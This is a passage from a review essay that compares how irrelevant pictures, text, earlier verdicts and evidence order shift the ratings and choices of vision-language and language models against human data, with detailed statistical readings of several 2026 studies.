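Zheng adapted an earlier experiment on people from Kuhnen and Knutson (2011). *The Influence of Affect on Beliefs, Preferences, and Financial Decisions* found that positive emotions such as excitement led people to take more risks and to feel more confident in their ability to evaluate investments, while negative emotions such as anxiety had the opposite effect. The pictures shifted the GPT models' choices in the same direction but didn't affect their confidence. Kuhnen and Knutson also found that people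 tended to ignore information that contradicted their earlier choices, which protected their good mood. The models' estimates stayed close to the correct probabilities and, according to Zheng, were more accurate than people's.

Scientific American's *Subliminal Cues Can Empty Wallets* describes a similar experiment, in which 24 people looked at happy, angry or neutral faces before choosing between two risky stocks and a safe bond. They chose the stocks far more often after happy faces than after neutral ones. Some faces appeared for only 30 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice the expression. The sample is small, and independent teams have repeatedly failed to reproduce other effects of incidental cues on people's decisions. The explanation in both experiments also involves a change in how people feel, and Zheng warns against treating the models' choices as evidence of emotions.

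There is no similar human result to rely on for Ong's pictures of kind and selfish people. Given the poor record of social priming, the pictures might well have no effect on people's choices in the game.

Other recent studies include human participants but test something different. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) ran a matched experiment with 40 native English speakers, who classified words as living or nonliving. Repeating a word made people faster and more accurate, and the gain in speed faded as more items came between the repetitions. In contrast, some instruction-tuned models did worse on repeated words. However, the primes were words, and their valence was not a factor. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) recruited 154 people for a study of how edited images influence models' choices, but those images show the options themselves, so they are a legitimate basis for choosing.

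Jiang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because people and models rated the same words beside the same photographs. Unrelated photographs raised LLaVA-1.5's ratings much more than people's. They were rating how easily a word evokes a mental image, not whether something is good or bad, but the result is a reason to doubt that people would respond to an irrelevant emotional picture as strongly as some models do.

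## How pictures and text shift each other's interpretation

Three studies offer the strongest human comparisons for multimodal models because they gave people and vision-language models the same pictures and the same task. The tasks were to judge how easily a word evokes a mental image, how natural a sentence sounds, and which of two products, houses, hotels or job candidates is better. Only the last task directly involved positive and negative evaluation, as the choices after emotional pictures did. The other two mainly show how a picture affects a judgment that isn't about the picture.

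Text can also change how a model interprets a picture. The studies of this effect concern animals, objects and diagnoses and have no matched human data, so they are evidence about the mechanism only.

### Words rated beside a photograph

In Jiang and colleagues' matched experiment, which used a scale from 1 to 7, replacing the white square with a retrieved photograph raised the ratings of people and of all five models. But it moved the models' ratings much further from the published human norms:

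| | RMSE, white square | RMSE, photograph | Average change in rating | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.15 | 1.20 | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| InternVL3 | 1.20 | 1.43 | +0.70 | +0.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.93 | 2.26 | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.42 | 1.76 | +1.02 | +0.40 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 2.03 | +1.15 | +0.03 |
| Pixtral | 1.36 | 2.02 | +1.77 | +0.21 |

With the white square, the participants' ratings differed from the norms by 1.15 points, partly because each of their figures is an average of only five ratings. InternVL3's error was about the same in that condition. People and models therefore differed in how much error the photograph added, which was 0.04 points for people and 0.23 to 0.66 for the models.

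The last column seems to contradict the others, since every model ranked the words better with photographs while its error grew. The two results are compatible because RMSE combines two kinds of error:

RMSE² = (signed error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)².

With the white square, Pixtral's ratings were on average 0.13 points too low, and its errors had a standard deviation of about 1.35. With photographs, its ratings were on average 1.65 points too high, but the standard deviation fell to about 1.17. Adding the same error to every rating doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking could improve because the errors varied less, even though the ratings were further from people's on average. The participants' ratings changed in the same way, but much less.

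Photographs probably helped the ranking because a clear match suggests that a word is easy to picture. The photographs clearly matched 72% of the words that are easy to picture and only 21% of those that are hard to picture. Qwen2.5-VL, whose ranking improved the most, raised its ratings by 1.33 points when the photograph clearly matched the word and by 0.44 points when it was unrelated.

A similar rise in ratings can also reduce or increase error, depending on where the ratings started. When photographs replaced the white square, Pixtral's ratings rose by 1.84 points for words that are easy to picture and by 1.70 for words that are hard to picture. It had rated the easy words about a point too low beside the white square, so its RMSE on them fell from 1.51 to 1.16. Its RMSE on the hard words more than doubled, from 1.19 to 2.63. Researchers who tested only concrete nouns would have concluded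 that photographs make Pixtral more accurate.

Photographs labeled as unrelated to the word barely changed people's ratings but raised Pixtral's by 1.65 points. These photographs may still have had some connection to their words, because a search tool had chosen each one for its word and the three researchers who labeled them agreed only moderately. In a separate test on the models, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the photographs among the words. Pixtral's ratings were only 0.45 points higher with the shuffled photographs than with a white square, compared with 1.75 points higher with the retrieved ones, and the ratings of Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL were lower than with a white square. The large upward shift thus seems to need some link between photograph and word, even if the labelers judged the two unrelated. Nobody has shown people the shuffled pairs, so the comparison with humans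 covers only the retrieved photographs.

### Compressed ratings

A context can also pull ratings toward the middle of a scale, raising the low ones and lowering the high ones. This is called compression. In its simplest form,

rating with context ≈ *c* + *k* × rating without context,

where *k* is between 0 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 4, for example, with *k* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, a rating of 1 becomes 1.3, a 4 becomes 3.7 and a 2.5 stays where it is. Compression is neither assimilation nor contrast, because the direction of the shift depends on the item and not on the context. It can also leave the average unchanged, so a study that reports only average shifts may miss it.

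Earlier experiments found that people's ratings of how natural a sentence sounded were compressed toward the middle of the scale after they read a passage of text. One explanation is that the extra mental effort makes readers cautious, so they avoid the ends of the scale. The other is coherence, since a clumsy sentence seems less bad in a passage that makes its meaning clear. Effort should compress both ends even when the passage is irrelevant, whereas coherence should mainly raise the ratings of bad sentences in relevant passages.

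Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) replaced the passage with a picture in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*. They took 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia, and made three worse versions of each by using old software to translate it into Czech, French or German and back. One sentence about the US sending more troops to Iraq came back as "we deployed with further 170 000 soldiers in 2007 increase troops". People rated the sentences from 1 (very unnatural) to 4 (very natural) with no picture, after a picture generated to fit the sentence, or after one made for a different sentence. When there was a picture, people first had to pick out its most prominent object, to make sure they looked at it.

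The pictures made almost no difference to people's ratings. Original sentences averaged 3.54 with no picture, 3.54 with a relevant one and 3.53 with an irrelevant one, while damaged sentences averaged 1.96, 2.02 and 1.94. The small rise for damaged sentences with relevant pictures fits the coherence explanation, and there is no sign of extra effort in the results. Jang and colleagues propose that people can ignore a picture more easily than a passage of text, which they have to process in the same way as the sentence. But they did not test the same sentences after a passage, so that comparison relies on older data.

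Only some models compressed their ratings after seeing pictures. GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did, much as people do after reading text, but InternVL3-8B's ratings spread outward, and Jang and colleagues have no explanation for that.

GPT-4o's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.89 without pictures and 0.87 or 0.88 with them, so the correlation alone would hardly have revealed that pictures shifted its ratings. Qwen's correlation fell from 0.84 to about 0.75, so pictures also changed the order in which it ranked the sentences.

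Extra text in the prompts, rather than the picture, may have compressed the models' ratings, since text compresses people's ratings. In the picture conditions, the prompts also contained the question about the prominent object and the model's own answer, while in the other condition they contained only the rating task. A condition with an extra question but no picture would show whether the text was responsible. People also answered the question, but their ratings showed no compression, so the two models do differ from people, whatever the cause.

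Rating naturalness means judging quality, so this study is closer to evaluation than the ratings of mental images are. However, a mangled sentence about troop numbers is bad because it is poorly written, which is different from the unpleasantness of a photograph of a car crash.

### Edited pictures of the options

In *Visual Persuasion*, people and models judged the thing shown in the picture. The researchers took 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and job applicants. An image editor first made every picture more appealing while keeping the object, building or person the same. Three search procedures then refined the edits over up to 30 rounds. Nine models and 64 people chose between pairs of pictures from the same category, such as an original photograph of one hotel and an edited photograph of another.

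The table shows how often they chose a picture when it was in a pair. The model figures are averages over all nine models, and the shifts are in percentage points, computed before rounding.

| Search procedure | People, original | People, final edit | Shift | Models, original | Models, final edit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30% | 62% | 31 | 30% | 67% | 37 |
| Visual Feedback Descent | 30% | 68% | 38 | 28% | 73% | 45 |
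| Competitive optimization | 29% | 66% | 37 | 28% | 70% | 42 |

Models and people shifted by similar amounts. With competitive optimization, individual models shifted by between 35 points (GPT-5.2) and 51 points (Qwen3-VL 235B), and people shifted by 37. The models' slightly larger shift overall may be partly an artifact. The researchers discarded a model's choice if it changed when the two pictures swapped places, but they kept all of the people's choices. Discarding those choices removes close calls and makes the models' remaining choices look more decisive.

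People's and models' choices differed much more when both pictures were final edits. Fifty other participants chose edits from the three procedures about equally often (51%, 48% and 52%, in the order of the table), while Qwen3-VL 235B chose them 13%, 60% and 77% of the time. None of the nine models chose the VisualTextGrad edits more than 31% of the time. The human sample is too small to detect slight preferences, but it would have revealed one as strong as the models'.

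One possible reason is that Visual Feedback Descent and competitive optimization kept an edit only if another model, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred the new picture in a direct comparison. VisualTextGrad used a language model's written criticism instead. The first two could therefore have kept edits that Gemini and other models prefer but people don't.

Choosing the better hotel is a positive evaluation, so this study bears on the subject more directly than the other two. But it isn't a clean test of framing, because many of the edits change the facts. The edited houses gained pools and fire pits, the applicants changed from sportswear into suits, and the hotel rooms gained champagne and fireplaces, which a traveler has good reason to prefer. The effect on people was largest for applicants, whose original pictures won 19% of the time and whose final ones won 72% with competitive optimization. It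 was smaller for products, at 38% and 60%.

### Verbal cues and ambiguous figures

The best-known ambiguous figure is a drawing that looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. People usually report one animal at a time, and what they have just heard or expect can influence which one. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, tested whether words influence models in the same way. They compared the models with people using earlier publications, not a new experiment.

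The duck-rabbit is over a century old, so models may have learned about it from text. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore also generated 50 new drawings that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit at another. They asked the models to list the animals in the picture, started the answer with "I see a", and measured the probability of each possible next word. Some prompts also contained a cue, such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter."

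The cues shifted the interpretation of ambiguous drawings but had very little effect on clear ones. In LLaVA-1.5, first-letter cues raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 when the drawing was ambiguous. When the drawing clearly showed only the other animal, the same cues left that probability between 0.03 and 0.05. When the drawing was clearly a rabbit and the model was told that the answer began with "d", it shifted toward *deer*, *dog* and *donkey* rather than *duck*.

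A first-letter cue is almost an instruction about which word to use, so its effect alone reveals little about how the model interprets the drawing. Responses to cues about meaning, such as Easter, are better evidence of a changed interpretation, but these cues had a weaker effect that varied more between models. One small model, SmolVLM, hardly responded to either kind. Rotating the picture slightly or adding a red circle near the rabbit's mouth could also change the interpretation from duck to rabbit.

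The models also tended to give only one reading of an ambiguous picture, as people do. When LLaVA-1.5 was about equally likely to answer duck or rabbit, the probability of an answer naming more than one animal was only about 10%. For pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, it was at least 98%.

These results don't involve judgments of good and bad, but they help predict where context should matter. Text could change the interpretation only when the picture supported both readings. So text should sway the interpretation of a photograph of an ambiguous facial expression more easily than that of a photograph of a funeral, though this study didn't test that.

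### Irrelevant text as a shift in the margin

Text that has nothing to do with a picture can also change a model's answer, and it does so in a surprisingly regular way. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, gave four models yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether a certain object is present, with and without a random sentence from Wikipedia. They filtered out sentences that resembled the picture or contained words like "yes" and "no". For each question they computed the decision margin,

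*m* = ln *P*(yes) − ln *P*(no),

which is positive if the model leans toward "yes", negative if it leans toward "no", and near zero if it is undecided. When they plotted the margins with the extra text against the margins without it, the points fell close to a straight line:

*m*(with text) ≈ *a* × *m*(without text) + *b*.

The slope *a* measures how much of the model's original preference remains, and *b* measures a shift toward one answer that is the same for every question. In a test of which objects are present, LLaVA-1.5 had an *a* of 0.55 and a *b* of −1.05 when a line introduced the sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image". The text thus roughly halved the model's preferences and shifted them all toward "no". A slope below 1 means that preferences are compressed, as ratings were earlier.

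The equation predicts which answers will change. The model is now undecided where *a* × *m* + *b* = 0, so the boundary between "yes" and "no" has moved from 0 to −*b*/*a*, or about 1.9. Counting only the two answers, a margin of 1.9 corresponds to a probability of 87% for "yes". Three examples show the consequences:

| Margin without text | *P*(yes) without text | Margin with text | *P*(yes) with text |
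|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1.15 | 76% |
| 1 | 73% | −0.5 | 38% |
| −3 | 5% | −2.7 | 6% |

Only the second answer flips. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the model's answers changed most often on questions where it had been unsure, which fits the results for ambiguous drawings.

They suggest that the line arises because the extra text competes for the model's attention. If a share *λ* of the attention stays on the original question and picture, the new margin would be roughly *λ* times the old one plus (1 − *λ*) times whatever the text favors by itself. With the values above, the text alone would have to favor "no" by about 10 to 1. Wang and colleagues present this as a motivation for the equation and not as a proof, and their own checks on the same test give reason for doubt:

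| Text added for LLaVA-1.5 | *a* | *b* | Margins that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly related" line and sentence, after the question | 0.55 | −1.05 | 16.5% |
| "Possibly related" line alone, after the question | 0.58 | −0.91 | 13.5% |
| "Possibly related" line and sentence, before the question | 0.73 | −0.04 | 3.7% |

The introductory line had nearly as large an effect with no sentence after it, and in another check longer sentences did not compress the margins more than short ones. If diluted attention fully explained the effect, the amount of text should matter. The model seems instead to respond to being told that a relevant caption is coming. Moving the text in front of the question removed almost all of the shift toward "no", so experimenters who add irrelevant text to a prompt should vary its position.

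LLaVA-1.5's actual answers also changed less often than the margins suggest. On this test, the "possibly related" text changed only 2.3% of its written answers. Other models did much worse. On a broader test, the same kind of text changed 42% of Qwen2-VL 7B's written answers and cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 60.1%, mostly because the model stopped answering "yes". The text usually pushed answers toward "no", but on a third test LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more often.

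The equation could also describe a choice between "positive" and "negative" if the margin were redefined. If it held there, a neutral-looking sentence in the prompt could make a model's evaluations both less extreme and more negative. This remains a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues tested only factual questions and had no human participants.

### Mentioning a scan without showing it

Merely telling models that brain data were available also had a large effect in a clinical setting. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 open models written records of 1,772 people from a German study of depression and asked them to classify each person. The group included 701 patients and 1,071 healthy controls. The records left out details that would give away the diagnosis, such as suicidal thoughts. Some prompts also stated that brain measurements and images were available,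 although they contained neither. Earlier research had found that brain scans do little to identify depression in this group.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of people labeled depressed who really are) and recall (the share of depressed people whom the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Text added to the record | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Ministral 3B |
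|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| Brain scans are available | 0.728 | 0.480 |
| Functional MRI data are included | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| A remark about the weather | 0.056 | 0.031 |

Falsely claiming that the prompt contained functional MRI data (scans of brain activity) helped Qwen nearly as much as mentioning brain scans in general. The weather remark made both models worse. Most of the larger models changed little. Replacing the real brain images with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a dog, didn't consistently lower performance.

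Much of these gains looks like a change in *b* in the margin equation, a general push toward one answer, rather than better diagnosis. With no added text, the two small models hardly ever answered "depressed", which kept their recall and therefore their F1 very low. Mentioning the scans raised the probability they gave to depression for both patients and healthy controls. A program that labeled everyone depressed would have a precision of 701/1,772, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. Ministral's F1 of 0.480 is below that, but Qwen's 0.728 is well above it, so Qwen must have used something in the records to tell patients from controls. It may have ranked people sensibly even without the added text, but with a threshold for "depressed" that was much too high.

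Vu and Balloccu found the same contrast between scans and weather in a second set of records, from a study of cognitive decline. In those records, however, mentioning scans worsened the performance of several models that had done well without it. A clinical psychologist read 48 of Qwen's written justifications for the depression cases and found clinical details that the model had no basis for, but still rated the justifications higher when the prompt included brain data.

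No clinicians took the same test, and a mention of a scan could influence them too. Outside research, doctors order brain scans for a reason, so mentioning one can suggest that somebody was worried about the patient. The mention may therefore convey more than it states, as when a speaker mentions failure instead of success. A reader who doesn't know that the German study planned scans for both patients and controls would then have some reason to lean toward illness. The model would still have no grounds for describing findings from a scan it never received.

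## Earlier items and side-by-side comparison

The context of a judgment often consists of other items of the same kind. A company that uses a model to grade essays or review code can save money by putting many items into one conversation. The model then judges each item with the others, and its own earlier verdicts, in its context.

Suppose a model grades a mediocre essay after five bad ones. A contrast effect would raise the grade, because the essay would seem better next to the bad ones. Consistency with the model's own earlier low grades would lower it. The model may also recalibrate, which means that the bad essays show it what range of work it is grading and it changes what it uses each grade for. Recalibration can change the grade even if the model's assessment of the essay stays the same.

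Researchers can test for consistency by keeping the earlier essays and changing only their grades. They can test for recalibration by asking for a judgment on a scale with a fixed meaning, such as how many candidates in a particular exam wrote a worse essay. Few studies do either, so the direction of a shift is usually the best available clue to its cause.

### A run of earlier verdicts

Temkit collected 84,088 responses from 12 models, which judged code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments ("Is this comment appropriate?") and meals ("Is this a healthy choice?"). Each topic had seven clearly good items, seven borderline ones and seven clearly bad ones. The models judged every item ten times in a new conversation and ten times after each of several histories of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.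 Temkit prepared the histories in advance with correct answers, so histories with mostly "no" answers also contained mostly bad items.

A history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals.

The direction of the average shift, about 5 percentage points, is harder to establish, because the paper's formula and its description of the results contradict each other. The formula is

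score = *P*(target answer | history) − *P*(target answer | no history),

where the target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two. A positive score after a one-sided history therefore means that the model conformed to it. The average score is negative, yet Temkit describes it as conformity and as a shift toward "no". Here is what the formula implies:

| History | Reported score (points) | Implied change in "yes" answers |
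|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −11.3 | +11.3 |
| Evenly split | −10.1 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 | +5.3 |

On this reading, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, by about 9 points on average. The overall average of about −5 points combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes", which partly cancel out.

Other results in the paper support the formula over the description. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten runs when they were presented alone, but approved all five in all ten runs after a mostly-"no" history. When it judged code in a new conversation, its average probability of beginning with "Yes" was 0.13, and both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories raised that probability. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability was 0.14 in a new conversation and also rose.

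There was also little room for a shift toward "no". Llama's score on code after an evenly split history was −45 points, but if it initially said "yes" only about 14% of the time, "no" could have risen by only about 14 points. The shift toward "yes" is therefore well supported for these two models on code. For the other ten models, the direction of the shift depends on whether Temkit applied the formula as written.

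### Items that match the history and items that oppose it

Temkit also separates items whose correct answer matches a one-sided history from items whose correct answer opposes it. The average score was +5.5 points for matching items and −11.6 for opposing ones, which the paper calls assimilation and contrast. Those labels are misleading if the formula is right, because a general rise in "yes" answers would count as positive when the target is "yes" and as negative when it is "no", producing the same split.

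The reported averages and regression estimates together imply roughly these changes in the share of "yes" answers, assuming groups of about equal size:

| Items | After mostly "no" | After an even split | After mostly "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | +14 | +14 | +12 |
| Borderline | +21 | +16 | +4 |
| Clearly bad | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of "yes" answers rose by about the same amount after every history for clearly good items and barely changed for clearly bad ones. The kind of history made much difference only for borderline items. They got "yes" about 17 percentage points more often after mostly bad items than after mostly good ones, which is the direction expected from a contrast effect. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers would have produced the opposite result.

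Recalibration could explain the general rise. In a new conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected almost all of the code, including most of the clearly good code. The examples of passing code in a history could lead the model to relax a standard that was too strict. Conversation length explains less of the rise, since the shift on code fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama when Temkit replaced the 50 evenly split verdicts with factual questions, such as the capital of France.

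It is unclear whether the models became more lenient or just more likely to say "yes". Temkit also asked "Should this code be rejected?", which makes "yes" the harsh answer, but reports only the relative size of the shifts, not their direction.

### Uncertain items and longer histories

Conversation histories had more influence when a model was unsure. The average score was −13.5 points on items where the model's answers varied most across new conversations, and −4.1 on items where it gave the same answer every time. People's judgments of which items were ambiguous did not predict a model's uncertainty well. Models gave the same answer in every new conversation for 79% of comparisons involving items Temkit had labeled ambiguous.

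The average score was no larger after 50 earlier verdicts than after 5. Most of the effect therefore seems to appear within the first five verdicts, though Temkit didn't test histories of one to four. The probabilities behind the answers kept changing in at least one model. Between 5 and 50 verdicts, Llama's probability of beginning with "Yes" rose by another 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and 13 after mostly-"yes" ones.

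Temkit also placed five mostly-"no" verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-verdict history that was otherwise evenly split. The scores for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama on code were almost the same in each case (−36, −39 and −38). Temkit concludes that five skewed verdicts are enough wherever they appear, but they may have added nothing, because evenly split histories alone gave these models scores of −30 and −45, an average of about −38.

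### When the verdicts are the model's own

The histories in that experiment were scripted, so the models had not given the earlier answers themselves. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) studied models' own verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in each prompt.

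Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Some of this gap could arise without any influence of one verdict on the next. Every batch contained the same proposals, so after the model accepts a good one, fewer good ones remain. If each proposal always received the same verdict, this alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding deal with the problem by estimating the quality of each proposal as well. In its simplest form, their model is

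log-odds of acceptance = proposal's quality + *β* × previous verdict + batch's leniency,

where the previous verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and a further term covers the first proposal in a batch. The estimate of *β* was negative for all three models, so an acceptance still made the next one less likely. For Claude Haiku 4.5, where the two verdicts before that also mattered, *β* was about −1.06. That cuts the odds of acceptance to about a third, which would take a proposal from a 60% chance of acceptance to 34%.

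Consistency can't explain a shift in this direction. Recalibration to a different range of proposals is also unlikely, because every batch had the same 30. A proposal may instead look worse after a good one, which is true contrast, or the model may be balancing its verdicts as if it had a limited number of acceptances. The same proposal sometimes got different verdicts in different batches, so adding the previous proposal's quality to the equation would help to separate these explanations.

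An earlier paper, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), found a similar shift in ratings of search results. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 generally gave documents lower relevance scores when the batch had opened with more relevant ones. The effect was smaller in Llama 2 than in the GPT models, and on at least one topic GPT-4 gave higher scores instead.

People don't necessarily react this way to the last thing they saw. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes on Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Voters were no harsher right after seeing answers from a strong model, and one analysis found them slightly milder. Voters did become harsher over the months, but the chatbots' average quality rose almost in a straight line over the same period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed. Voting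 on chatbots is also too different from accepting proposals to serve as a human baseline for Li and Ding's models.

### Evidence order and interim ratings

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested a related question: whether giving an interim rating of a case changes the final one. They used six simplified versions of real Polish criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either only after both parts or after each part. Each model completed 720 trials. Their ratings can be compared directly with those from an earlier experiment with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys.

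The table shows the average final ratings:

| | Innocence last, one rating | Innocence last, with interim rating | Guilt last, one rating | Guilt last, with interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. When they gave a single rating, the difference was 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. The evidence is the same in either order, so a judge who weighs it by the rules of probability should reach the same conclusion both times.

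In people, an interim rating strengthened the influence of the evidence presented last. It lowered the final rating by 0.54 points when the evidence of innocence came last and raised it by 0.39 when the evidence of guilt came last. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points.

Each pair of changes can be split into a general shift and a shift toward the later evidence:

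general shift = (change with guilt last + change with innocence last) / 2

shift toward later evidence = (change with guilt last − change with innocence last) / 2.

| | General shift | Shift toward later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | +0.99 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.15 | 0.19 |

The models therefore shared the human tendency to some extent, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o showed a general rise of almost a full point. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias and suggest that the model may have anchored on its own earlier output.

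That explanation fits only one of the two orders. A model that has just read evidence of guilt would probably give a high interim rating, and staying close to it would raise the final rating. After evidence of innocence, the interim rating would probably be low, and staying close to it would lower the final rating, but GPT-4o's final rating rose the most in that case. Consistency alone therefore looks like a poor explanation, though this is an inference because the paper doesn't report the interim ratings. Bessis and colleagues propose replacing the interim rating with a question unrelated to guilt, which would show whether any extra question has the same effect.

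The comparison has some weaknesses. People read the cases in Polish, while the models read them in English. Each person also judged several cases, while the models started a new conversation for each one. The computer assigned the models' cases to conditions at random, so each condition's average covers a slightly different mix of cases. GPT-5.2's change of 0.04 points is therefore not meaningful. Repeating the experiment at a lower temperature gave almost the same ratings.

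### Rating wins and losses alone or together

The clearest evidence of recalibration comes from Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12 in an even-odds gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). All ten rated each amount in a separate prompt. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano also rated the amounts one at a time with their earlier trials in view (the memory condition) and all together in a single prompt (joint evaluation).

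Marks and Vollberg summarize the ratings with a value function like the one in prospect theory,

*v*(*x*) = *β*gain · *x*^*ρ*gain for a gain of *x* pounds

*v*(*x*) = −*β*loss · |*x*|^*ρ*loss for a loss.

The scale *β* is the rating at £1, and the exponent *ρ* describes how fast ratings grow with the amount. Doubling the amount multiplies the rating by 2^*ρ*, so the rating doubles when *ρ* is 1, which makes the curve a straight line, but rises by only 15% when *ρ* is 0.2.

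These are the fitted values, with the ratings they imply for £10:

| Model and condition | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Win £1 | Lose £1 | Win £10 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, separate | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18 | −15 | 29 | −23 |
| Kimi K2.5, memory | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11 | −13 | 40 | −42 |
| Kimi K2.5, joint | 0.96 | 0.87 | 5 | −6 | 42 | −44 |
| GPT-5 nano, separate | 0.16 | 0.17 | 27 | −23 | 39 | −34 |
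| GPT-5 nano, memory | 0.34 | 0.45 | 21 | −16 | 46 | −46 |
| GPT-5 nano, joint | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 | −2 | 15 | −15 |

Kimi rated winning £10 about 1.6 times as highly as winning £1 when the two were in separate prompts, and about nine times as highly when it evaluated them together. The ratio in the memory condition was between these two.

A model shown only "£1" has no information about whether the other amounts are pennies or thousands. Once it is shown them, it can spread its ratings across the scale. When Kimi was shown the other amounts, its rating for winning £1 fell and its rating for winning £10 rose, both moving away from its ratings for the other amounts. Each shift would look like a contrast effect in a study that tested only one amount. But the full set of ratings forms a nearly straight line, which suggests that Kimi recalibrated its use of the scale.

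The format may also have affected the ratings. In joint evaluation, the models returned one long list of numbers, which could encourage them to spread the ratings out. But the memory condition kept the one-at-a-time format and still straightened the curves, so format can't explain the whole effect. Some of GPT-5 nano's joint ratings may also have repeated the amounts. Marks and Vollberg checked for such answers, and their conclusions held when they removed the suspicious ones.

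The curves straightened again when the two models rated percentage gains and losses on a stock. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 in separate evaluation, 0.52 to 0.68 in the memory condition and 0.98 to 0.99 in joint evaluation.

### Gains that feel stronger than losses

In separate evaluation, eight of the nine models trained to follow instructions had a higher *β* for gains than for losses. The difference ranged from 1.2 points for GPT-5.2 to 24.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, which rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly than gains below about £2 and gains more strongly above that.

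Marks and Vollberg ran no new human experiment, but in the one they adapted, people rated gains and losses about equally strongly, unlike the models. The models' curves were also much more bent than the usual human estimate, with exponents of 0.01 to 0.37 compared with 0.88 in prospect theory. But the 0.88 comes from choices rather than ratings, so it can't be used to measure how much more bent the models' ratings are than people's.

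They suggest that the models may have learned the emphasis on gains from human writing, which uses positive words more often than negative ones. Training models to give agreeable answers could have the same effect, but it can't be the only cause. The tenth model, a version of Llama 3.1 405B without such training, also rated gains more strongly (36.9 against 28.3 at £1). This result is tentative because it comes from an earlier run with slightly different prompts.

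Comparison mostly reduced the difference between ratings of gains and losses, but it straightened the curves more reliably. GPT-5 nano still rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss in the memory condition, and Kimi rated losses slightly more strongly than gains in joint evaluation. For stocks, the difference was clear only in separate evaluation.

### Choices that don't follow the ratings

The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. If Gemini 3 Flash had chosen by its separate ratings, it would have accepted some very bad bets. On its fitted curves, a £6 win rated about +49 and a £12 loss about −32, so an even chance of either would have rated better than getting nothing, although it loses £3 on average.

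Gemini didn't choose this way. It was one of five models that took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was better on average than the sure option, and at most 10% of the time when it was worse. Some other models were less reliable, such as GPT-4o-mini, which took the gamble 53.6% of the time when it was worse.

The models' choices showed little sign of loss aversion either. The estimated weight on losses, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine models. For people, the weight is 2.25 in prospect theory and about 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis.

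Marks and Vollberg also tried to predict the choices of Kimi and GPT-5 nano from each model's own fitted ratings. These predictions did no better than predictions based on money, except for Kimi in the memory condition. Even there, they did no better than a money-based prediction fitted separately to each simulated participant.

These results suggest that a rating made in isolation is a poor guide to what the same model will choose. They don't prove that the models have one set of values for feelings and another for decisions, because a choice always puts at least two outcomes side by side, and side-by-side ratings were also nearly linear and mostly balanced between gains and losses. Humans differ from the models here too, since comparing gains with losses tends to make people weigh losses more heavily.

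### The missing test with emotional pictures

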